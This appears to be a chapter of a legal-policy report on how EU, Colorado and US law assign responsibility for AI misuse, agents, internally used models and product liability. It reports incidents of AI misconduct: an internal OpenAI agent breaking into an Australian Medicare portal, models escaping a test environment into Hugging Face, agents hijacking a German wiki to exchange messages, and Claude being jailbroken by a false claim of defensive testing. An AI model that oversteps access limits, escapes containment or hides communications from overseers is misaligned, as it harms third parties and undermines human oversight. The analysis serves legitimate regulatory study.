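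## Misuse and repurposing of general-purpose systems

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control over it, unlike a developer that publishes a model's weights. But many of the company's legal duties depend on what it says the chatbot is for.

Under the EU Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This definition works for the Vendor's hiring tool, which has one purpose that the Vendor can test, but it works badly for a chatbot, which has many possible uses. If the law treated all of those uses as intended, every chatbot would be high-risk because it could be used for recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams. Counting only the uses a provider names would let the provider avoid the heaviest duties by not naming any.

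### An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose the Employer stops using the Vendor's product and subscribes to an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot's supplier, the Maker, built it on its own model and forbids customers to use it for hiring decisions under its terms. A recruiter writes a standing instruction, uploads a job description and 200 CVs, and interviews only the ten people the chatbot ranks highest.

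When the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment in December 2027, this ranking system will need a provider. Under Article 25, the Employer becomes the provider by giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, but only if the chatbot was not already high-risk when the Maker sold it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make this harder for the Maker to show. If a company presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote the banned use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and notes that many companies explicitly advertise such systems for human resources and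 recruitment.

If the Maker has ruled out hiring in all its material, the Employer becomes the provider. The Maker does not have to help the Employer if it has also "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, as it has here. The Employer could still perform some of a provider's duties. It could submit the same CV with different ages and compare the scores, keep logs, and give someone the authority to overrule the ranking. But it could not document the training data, and its test results would go out of date whenever the Maker changed the model.

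The result is different if the Maker's website shows recruiters using the chatbot to compare candidates. On the Commission's reading, the chatbot was then high-risk from the start, so the Maker is the provider of a high-risk system that it never assessed as one, and the Employer is only a deployer. The Maker cannot use the exception for forbidden changes, because the Employer did not change an ordinary system into a high-risk one.

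The hardest case lies between these two. Suppose the terms forbid hiring decisions, while the advertising promises help with any office task and never mentions recruitment. The Maker has not promoted the forbidden use, but it has not met the draft's requirement to exclude that use "across all materials". The Maker could reply that the Act defines intended purpose by what a provider specifies, and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside it. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft keeps this distinction and does not treat foreseeable misuse in itself as part of the intended purpose. Yet the draft also says that vague marketing is most likely to make a high-risk use part of the intended purpose when that use is feasible and foreseeable. Foreseeability therefore counts against a company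 only if its marketing was vague. A court might not accept the draft's approach if it means that a company intends every use it fails to exclude.

The guidelines will not bind a court. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

Two authorities could also disagree about which company is the provider, because the AI Office supervises the Maker and an Irish authority supervises the Employer. The Irish authority might treat the Employer as the provider while the AI Office thinks the Maker was the provider from the start. Until this is settled, each company can argue that the other is responsible, the Employer by citing the advertising and the Maker by citing its terms, and neither will have assessed the ranking system.

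### Colorado's exclusion for conversational tools

Colorado's 2026 act excludes technology that answers questions or generates content for consumers in natural language. The Colorado General Assembly attached two conditions:

1. The technology is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision, such as whom to hire.
2. An acceptable use policy prohibits the use of its output in such decisions.

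The Maker's terms meet the second condition. The first depends on the words "by a person", which the legislature did not limit to the developer, so they include the Employer, a legal person. Its recruiter configured the chatbot to rank applicants and intended to act on the ranking. Read literally, the first condition therefore fails and the exclusion no longer applies. The Employer is a deployer and owes applicants the usual notices and human review.

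The Employer could argue that "a person" means the supplier, since suppliers are usually the ones who advertise and market technology. But the chatbot would then fall outside the act however the Employer used it. The Employer would owe applicants no notice because the Maker had a policy against ranking them, even though the Employer had ignored that policy. A court would probably prefer the literal reading. Under that reading, though, the exclusion protects almost nobody who needs it, because anyone who deliberately ranks applicants with a chatbot intends to use it for that decision.

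It is less clear whether the chatbot has a developer. If the recruiter's standing instruction "modifies" the chatbot, then it has no developer, like the retailer's adapted screening tool.

If an instruction is not a modification, the Maker may still be a developer, because the Employer's use has brought the Maker's technology under the act, but it would owe the Employer no documents. A developer that learns of a use has to provide them only if the use is consistent with the "intended and contracted uses", and the Maker's contract forbids this one. The Maker could therefore discover that the Employer is ranking applicants, do nothing, and still comply. It also would not share liability for discrimination under the act. Under either reading, the Maker owes the Employer no documents unless it has also advertised the chatbot for hiring.

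| Question | Maker rules out hiring in all its material | Maker's terms forbid hiring, but its advertising promotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the EU provider of the ranking system? | Employer | Maker, under the Commission's draft |
| Does the Maker have to help the Employer comply with the EU Act? | No | Yes, it owes a provider's duties, including instructions for use |
| Who is the Colorado deployer? | Employer | Employer |
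| Who owes the Employer documents in Colorado? | Nobody | Maker |

The first column is defensible because the Maker did what it could in writing, gave up sales to personnel departments, and could not reasonably test its chatbot for a use it had forbidden. But that allocation leaves the Applicant worse off, because the only company with duties is the one that knows least about the model.

### When the user means harm

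The Employer is careless rather than malicious, and it lacks information. It has offices and a reputation, and regulators can find it and order it to stop.

Someone who uses an image generator to undress a photograph of a colleague is clearly at fault and needs no documents to know that the act is wrong. But the victim may be unable to find out who made the image. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes services that give away the first few images and ask only for an email address. The EU Act also leaves private users to criminal law. Legislators have turned to suppliers because a duty on the user is often unenforceable.

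### What the duties on systemic risk cover

The EU already requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including some from misuse that the provider never intended. The EU's code of practice names four risks that signatories must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. The first three mainly concern what users might do.

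These duties cover large-scale harm, so one fake image does not qualify, however serious it is for the person in it. Under the code, signatories should also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so large numbers of fake images from one model might count. But an image generator can cause this kind of harm without being among the most capable models, in which case its provider would have no systemic-risk duties.

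### The EU ban on sexual images without consent

In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. The images caused an international outcry (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). The European Commission, two British regulators and Ireland's data protection authority opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexual images, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). EU legislators then added a ban on AI nudification tools to the amendments they were already negotiating, and it took effect on 2 December 2026.

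The AI Act's ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The consent rule does not apply to cartoons or to medical images made with the patient's consent. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

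The European Parliament and Council gave suppliers and deployers different responsibilities. A supplier may not put a system on the EU market in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate the banned material.
- The system makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

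A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary work does not break the ban, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude image, but the generator's supplier may well have broken it. If the agency deliberately bypasses a well-protected generator's filters to make the material, the agency breaks the ban and the supplier probably does not. Each company is responsible for what it controls and cannot rely on the other to meet that responsibility.

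The rule for the second situation departs from the rules on high-risk systems. Under the high-risk rules, a Maker that consistently excludes hiring can avoid responsibility for a ranking it could easily have foreseen. A similar exclusion would not protect the supplier of an image generator, because the ban depends on whether the supplier's safeguards work. The legislators' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and restricting use. But a written restriction could hardly prevent anything "reliably", as the ban requires, unless the supplier also enforced it.

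The ban and its explanatory recital set different standards for how well safeguards must work. The ban requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. A supplier whose filter stops 99% of attempts would prefer the recital's standard, because 10,000 of every million attempts would still succeed.

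This approach suits hiring less well, because sexual images without consent are always wrong, whereas ranking applicants is legal and can be done well. Requiring chatbots to refuse when someone uploads a job description and several CVs would also obstruct a careers adviser comparing sample CVs or a researcher testing the chatbot for bias. Legislators could instead require the supplier to warn the user that the terms forbid hiring decisions, which would at least make it harder for an employer to claim ignorance.

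### Open-source image generators

The ban also applies to open-source image generators, but the legislators took into account that suppliers lack control over them after release. A company that offers its generator through a website might have to track and report misuse. Someone who publishes the software itself only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for that kind of release, such as fixing the next version.

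That makes the safeguards at release more important, and a supplier's duty to provide them depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". A supplier has to plan for users who get around a filter by rewording their requests. It is probably not responsible if someone retrains the model on pornography. The case of a user who deletes the line of code that runs the filter is less clear. If that counts as a significant modification, a developer could comply by publishing a capable generator with an easily deleted filter. If it does not, developers of open systems will need protection that is harder to remove, for example by keeping sexual images out of the training data.

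The Act does not define the phrase. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Suppliers that authorities cannot reach

Placing the duty on suppliers helps only if authorities can reach them. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The report appeared the next day, so it shows that the sites did not withdraw voluntarily but provides little evidence of how enforcement will turn out. A week before the ban, 81 members of the European Parliament also raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it, The Brussels Times reported.

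The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta for checks on such apps (Newpost.gr's *Η ΕΕ απαγορεύει το ψηφιακό «γδύσιμο» ανθρώπων χωρίς συγκατάθεση* (2026)). These companies are easier to find than the operator of an anonymous website, but the ban may not apply to them as stores or advertising platforms. The ban covers placing a system on the market (first supplying it in the EU), putting it into service and using it. A store that lists another company's app probably does none of these. The EU's rules for online platforms may still require these companies to act once they know about an illegal app.

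### Usage policies as a control and as a defence

A usage policy can work as a control if the supplier monitors for violations and acts on them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in cyberattacks on about thirty organisations. The attackers had told the model that they were doing defensive security tests. Anthropic detected the activity, closed the accounts as it identified them and notified those affected, although a few of the attacks had succeeded. The case is evidence that a supplier can enforce its policy against determined users, but only weak evidence of how often suppliers do so, because a company can report only the misuse it finds.

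Grok's developer, xAI, already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people when users began to generate them in large numbers with Grok. X restricted the function only after an outcry. The users were violating the policy, but without enforcement it did not protect the people depicted.

The laws differ in what they require of a supplier that restricts how its system is used. Colorado's exclusion requires a policy but does not require the supplier to enforce it. Under the Commission's draft on high-risk systems, the supplier must also keep its advertising consistent with its terms, which may reduce its sales. But it could do this without ever checking what customers do. Only the ban on sexual images makes the supplier responsible for whether its restrictions work.

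Requiring enforcement everywhere has drawbacks. To find out whether the Employer is ranking applicants, the Maker would have to examine its customers' conversations, which here contain the personal data of 200 people who never agreed to this. Many businesses would refuse to buy a chatbot on those terms. An automated check that recognises a batch of CVs and stores nothing would be less intrusive, but the Maker has little reason to build one under Colorado's act, because it has no duties to the Employer whether or not it knows about the ranking.

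## AI agents and models used by the company that built them

AI agents are programs that use a language model to pursue a goal with little human supervision, by taking a series of actions such as searching websites, sending emails and making payments. The recruiter who ranked applicants with a chatbot still had to decide whom to invite, but an agent can make that decision too.

The roles of developer, provider, deployer and user fit agents badly because several companies each control part of what an agent does. They also fit badly when an AI company uses or tests its own unreleased model, because there is no sale and no separate deployer. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September.

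### Who controls an agent

Suppose the Employer gives an agent the goal of filling five engineering posts. The agent searches a professional network, pays an outside service to check qualifications, ranks the candidates and rejects most of them by email.

| Party | What it controls | Likely EU role |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's training and abilities | Provider of a general-purpose model |
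| Agent builder | The tools the agent may use and its standing instructions | Provider of an AI system, high-risk if meant for recruitment |
| Tool supplier | The qualification checks | Supplier to a high-risk provider, or none |
| Employer | The goal, and the accounts it lets the agent use | Deployer |
| Agent | The steps it takes | None |

The agent has no role under EU law because providers and deployers are people, companies, public authorities or other bodies. The ISO roles also belong to people and organisations. An agent can carry out some of NIST's tasks, such as monitoring another system, but it cannot be accountable for them.

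*Regulating AI Agents* points out that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but many are not high-risk. An agent that books business travel, for example, creates few duties for its builder or user. If the underlying model has systemic risk, the heaviest duties may then fall on the model's maker.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* divides the parties into developers, deployers, users and recipients. It uses "deployer" for a party that adapts a model for a particular use, as the agent builder does here, and "user" for the party that EU law calls the deployer. The Applicant is a recipient, someone who experiences the agent's action but has no part in producing it.

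### Duties that depend on predicting the agent

The user of an agent sets the goal, and the agent works out how to reach it. This makes it hard to apply a law that assigns duties by intended purpose. Suppose the Employer only asks an agent to clear the backlog in the personnel department's inbox, and the agent ranks the job applications it finds there and rejects half of them. The Employer can deny having changed the agent's purpose, because it never asked for a ranking, and the agent builder can say that all its material excluded hiring as a use. A regulator might reply that anyone who lets an agent act freely on job applications has given it a hiring purpose, but the Act does not settle this.

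An agent's behaviour can also change as it accumulates interactions, which *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls "runtime behavioural drift", a term borrowed from Nannini and colleagues. A company that substantially modifies a system becomes its new provider, but no company makes the change when behaviour drifts. The original provider still has to monitor the system, though it may see little of what the agent does in a customer's accounts.

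Testing beforehand is a weak substitute. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine in the company's office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to staff who asked. An improved version did much better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A provider that had tested it only in Anthropic's office could have honestly documented good results, and a deployer who followed the instructions would have had no warning. These were 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but a good result in one workplace would still be limited evidence about another.

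The paper also describes the Act's rules on human oversight as ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. The Employer could assign a trained recruiter to watch the agent, but the agent saves little work if the recruiter has to approve every step. A recruiter who reviews only the final shortlist is too late to stop the rejection emails.

Some risks arise only from how components interact. For example, the agent might interpret "not verified" in the qualification service's reply as "failed", when it means only that the service has no record. Neither supplier has withheld anything, because neither knew of the problem before the two products were combined.

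### What the papers recommend

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes keeping the regulated user primarily responsible while extending regulation to the companies that supply it. Each party's responsibility would depend on its contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. The paper also recommends that regulators act earlier, because supervision after the event does little to manage the risks of a system that acts on its own.

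This works when someone can trace the failure to one company. If the agent builder gave the agent access to payroll records it didn't need, the builder should answer for that. It works less well for the misread reply, because both suppliers can truthfully say they didn't foresee it. Keeping the user primarily responsible at least means someone must answer for the failure, but here that is the Employer, who knew least. Microsoft, which sells AI to many such users, helped fund the research, but the proposal would also increase suppliers' duties.

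*Regulating AI Agents* focuses more on regulators. It argues that rules written for separate models and systems will miss risks that arise in use, and that occasional checks do not equip authorities to oversee agents or intervene in their actions. Continuous oversight would require technical staff, whom governments struggle to recruit, and records of the agent's actions. The agent's builder is well placed to keep those records because it decides which tools the agent can call.

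### One company as provider and deployer

AI companies routinely use their models before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Staff may use unreleased models for anything from personnel work to developing the next model.

A company that uses its own AI model is both provider and deployer, so no customer asks difficult questions or reports problems back. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is intended to create some separation of roles inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough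 staff, money, information and computing power, but those people may all work for the same company.

### When the EU Act covers an unreleased model

The EU AI Act fairly clearly covers AI systems that a company builds for its own use in the EU, because supplying a system for that purpose counts as putting it into service. An American lab that gives its Dublin staff an internal coding agent is therefore probably both the agent's provider and its deployer. Pistillo argues that the Act may also apply if the agent runs only in America but staff in the EU use its output.

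The rules for general-purpose models are harder to apply to internal use, because they begin when a provider places the model on the EU market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the European Commission's guidelines list some internal uses as examples of placing a model on the market. These are uses in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

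Under this test, a lab that uses an unreleased model to screen its own job applicants is covered, while one that only uses it to summarise meeting notes is probably not. The test is harder to apply when a model helps to build the lab's next commercial model, because the lab could call this purely internal work and a regulator could call it essential to the product sold to customers.

Pistillo makes a broader argument based on Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its maker builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model can do little useful work until someone connects it to other software, so Pistillo argues that this rule would cover all but a few internally used models. But the recital excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo accepts that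 the question remains open.

An internal version of a model already on sale may also be covered, because the Commission counts the two as one model if they come from the same training run. This reasoning would not apply to an entirely new model.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. Andrš was responding to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub. According to OpenAI's own report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role.

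### The research and testing exemptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo borrows two tests from EU chemicals law, scale and purpose, to separate such research from research on products. Under these tests, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but a model that helps the company use its chips more efficiently would not be.

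Neither test is fully reliable, because the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, as Pistillo acknowledges, and a discovery about how models learn may be used in a product a year later.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover later use of the finished model or testing in real-world conditions. After the Hugging Face incident and a similar one involving Anthropic, MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed updating. It is unclear how the exemption applies when a company meant to keep a test contained but the model reached real systems.

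Outside testers make responsibility even harder to assign. OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations by two outside partners. It attributed them to the testing set-up combined with the models' growing abilities, so the tester and the developer each controlled part of the cause. Unlike ISO, the EU AI Act has no role for evaluators. A tester might count as a deployer under the Act, unless the testing exemption covers its work.

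### Internal use under the frontier laws

The frontier laws place duties on whoever trains a model, so those duties don't depend on whether the model is on the market. Pistillo contrasts California's law, which explicitly covers catastrophic risks from internal use, with the EU Act, which doesn't mention them.

The state laws define more clearly who is covered, but their scope is narrower. From December 2027, a lab that used its own unreleased model to reject older job applicants would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer in the EU. The frontier laws would impose no duties on it, because a biased shortlist is not a catastrophic risk. In Colorado, the lab would be only a deployer.

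### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

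| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

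OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It told the agency at least 29 days later, through an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted anything.

Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been compromised. The government caused some of the delay itself, since the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

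### The same breach in Ireland or the United States

Suppose the agent had broken into a similar portal in Ireland or an American state on the same dates.

| Role | Would OpenAI have held it? | What the role would have required |
|---|---|---|
| EU provider of a model with systemic risk | Yes, if the internal model counted as on the market | Report a serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay |
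| EU provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Probably not: research on medical spending is not a listed use | Nothing; these duties had not begun |
| California large frontier developer | Yes, if the model was above the compute threshold | Manage catastrophic risks from internal use; report a critical safety incident within 15 days |
| New York or Illinois large frontier developer | Not yet: the duties had not begun | In future, report a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
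| Colorado developer or deployer | No: the agent made no decision about a person's job, loan or similar matter | Nothing |

Even under the two roles that might have applied, OpenAI would not clearly have had to report the incident. In the EU, a serious incident means, broadly, serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Reading some non-public statistics files may not qualify. California law counts a loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law's other categories, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, do not obviously fit either. OpenAI might still have faced a penalty in California if it had broken a promise in its published framework about supervising internal agents.

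If the breach had qualified in California, the 15 days would have run from its discovery. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. The 54 days before 12 August would not have counted. A deadline that starts at discovery does little to make a company check its records promptly, so how soon it reports a breach depends on how closely it watches its own agents.

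The EU's requirement to report "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act covered that incident but may not cover future ones. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was prompt. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

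The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on model providers on 2 August, after the breach but before OpenAI notified Australia. It would probably not have started with a fine. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

None of these roles would have required OpenAI to tell the agency that ran the portal. Reports go to the AI Office or the state, which may not pass them on. The agency is neither provider nor deployer, because it did not supply the AI agent or choose to use it. Cybersecurity laws might require a warning, but the AI laws give the agency no right to one, even though it is the organisation that most needs to fix the weakness.

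## What product liability, courts and contracts recover

A company that fits none of the roles in the AI laws may still have to pay damages, because civil liability depends on whether the claimant suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates and whether the defendant is legally responsible for it. Civil liability therefore fills some of the gaps in those laws, mostly where AI injures someone or damages their property.

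### The revised Product Liability Directive

The main EU law on compensation for harm from defective AI is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The new rules cover products that a company first supplies or uses in the EU from 9 December 2026. The published text originally said "after 9 December", while the old directive covered only products supplied before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

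Under the Directive, software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and AI systems are explicitly included. Information and "mere source code" don't count. The Directive doesn't mention model weights, but a court could treat them as a component, because a component can be any intangible item that a manufacturer integrates into a product.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

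The Directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, sells it under their own name or makes it for their own use. It treats EU providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Makers of defective components are liable too, and so is anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

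If the Vendor's product injured someone, the companies in the hiring example would be in these positions:

| Party | Position under the Directive | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Component manufacturer, if weights count as a component | It published the weights outside any commercial activity |
| Host | Probably none | It only stores other people's files |
| Tuner | Component manufacturer, on the same condition | As for the Lab, or the defect was in a part of the model it did not affect |
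| Vendor | Manufacturer | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available |
| Employer | None, unless it substantially modifies the product | It only uses the product |

Unlike the AI Act's rules on modified models, product liability has no compute threshold. If the Tuner's version was defective and made the Vendor's product defective, the Tuner can be liable however little training it did.

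An injured person can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, which then divide the cost among themselves under national law. In Colorado's discrimination cases, however, the court assigns each company a share of the fault. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are also liable. The AI Act requires the Lab to appoint a representative, so a victim may have someone in the EU to sue, but only if the Lab has complied.

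The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for anything except security, compatibility or interoperability. Free supply can also be commercial in other cases, so a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services might be liable, while a non-profit that publishes the same weights normally would not be. Unlike the AI Act's open-source exemption, the Directive's exclusion also applies to models with systemic risk.

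If the exclusion protects the Lab, the injured person can still sue the Vendor, which is liable for defects in the Lab's model because it built the model into a commercial product.

### Proving that AI was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse, and a warning alone doesn't make an unsafe product safe. A chatbot's supplier therefore can't avoid liability for injuries just by forbidding a common use in its terms. Such a ban can, however, reduce the supplier's duties under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

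The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This could apply to Matthias's self-adjusting elevator if it injured someone.

Victims rarely have the evidence to prove a defect in an AI system, so the Directive helps them in stages:

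1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it to present the evidence in an understandable form. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets.
3. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product had an obvious malfunction, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
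4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI works. Regulation also helps claimants, because a system that lacks legally required logging can be presumed defective.

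These rules address part of the problem of duties that companies can't perform, since a company that says it can't explain its product may lose the case. But defendants only have to disclose evidence at their disposal. The Vendor has no records of the Tuner's training data, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the claimant might have to sue the Tuner as well to see those records.

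Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they supplied the product. They can't use this defence if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update that is still within their control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers clearly keeps that control. The Lab's position is less clear, because it can publish a corrected model but can't replace the copies that others have downloaded.

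### Damage the Directive does not cover

The Directive compensates people, not companies, for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work.

A victim who suffers one of these can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as income lost while in hospital. But purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination aren't grounds for a claim by themselves. Matthias's executive, who was stuck in the elevator at considerable cost but unhurt, would recover nothing.

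The same limit applies to AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Someone may therefore have a claim under the Directive if an agent deletes their family photographs, but not if it makes a bad investment for them.

The Applicant's main losses are the job and its pay, which the Directive does not compensate. The Applicant might have a claim if the rejection caused a medically recognised illness, but would have to persuade a court that an unfair ranking made the product unsafe and that the ranking caused the illness. The Directive's exclusion of discrimination would not necessarily defeat such a claim, because it covers discrimination by itself. The claim would still be an unusual use of product liability law.

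### National laws are not all ready

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and seven, including Ireland, had taken early steps. The firm knew of no public progress in the remaining five.

Germany's parliament passed its product liability law in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had consulted on a draft but had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

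A delay in passing national law matters to victims because a directive doesn't by itself create obligations between private parties. If Ireland misses the deadline, someone injured there by defective software would have to rely on existing Irish law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. The injured person might also be able to claim against the state for the delay.

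The rules will vary between countries even after every country has acted. Finland will keep manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany lets most manufacturers avoid liability for such defects. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for victims to rely on the presumptions. It is uncertain whether EU law permits this wording.

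### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered any kind of damage that national law compensates, including discrimination, and the Commission gave biased recruitment as an example.

The proposal would have helped claimants by letting courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output, if the claimant proved the fault and showed that it had probably influenced the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

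Suppose the Vendor instructed the Employer to compare scores by age group, but the Employer never did. If a court accepted this as fault, it could have presumed that the failure contributed to the Applicant's low score. Without the presumption, the Applicant may have to show what the comparison would have revealed and what the Employer would have done about it.

Under EU equality law, an employer already has to prove that it did not discriminate once an applicant establishes facts that suggest it did. The proposal would mainly have helped the Applicant by giving access to those facts and by making a claim against the Vendor easier if national law allowed one. It would not have created any new right to compensation.

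The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a disagreement in the European Parliament that became public in October 2026. Socialists and Greens want liability rules back, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient. But the AI Act mainly lets authorities fine companies or restrict their products, and the fines don't compensate victims.

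### Mobley v. Workday: a vendor as the employer's agent

American courts have begun to assign responsibility for AI under laws that do not define AI roles such as developer or deployer. The most relevant case for the Applicant is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Mobley alleges that the screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not an employer.

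The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's case against Workday to continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The court held that Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday was an "employer", a legal term that includes an employer's agents. It rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency" (U.S. District Court, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*).

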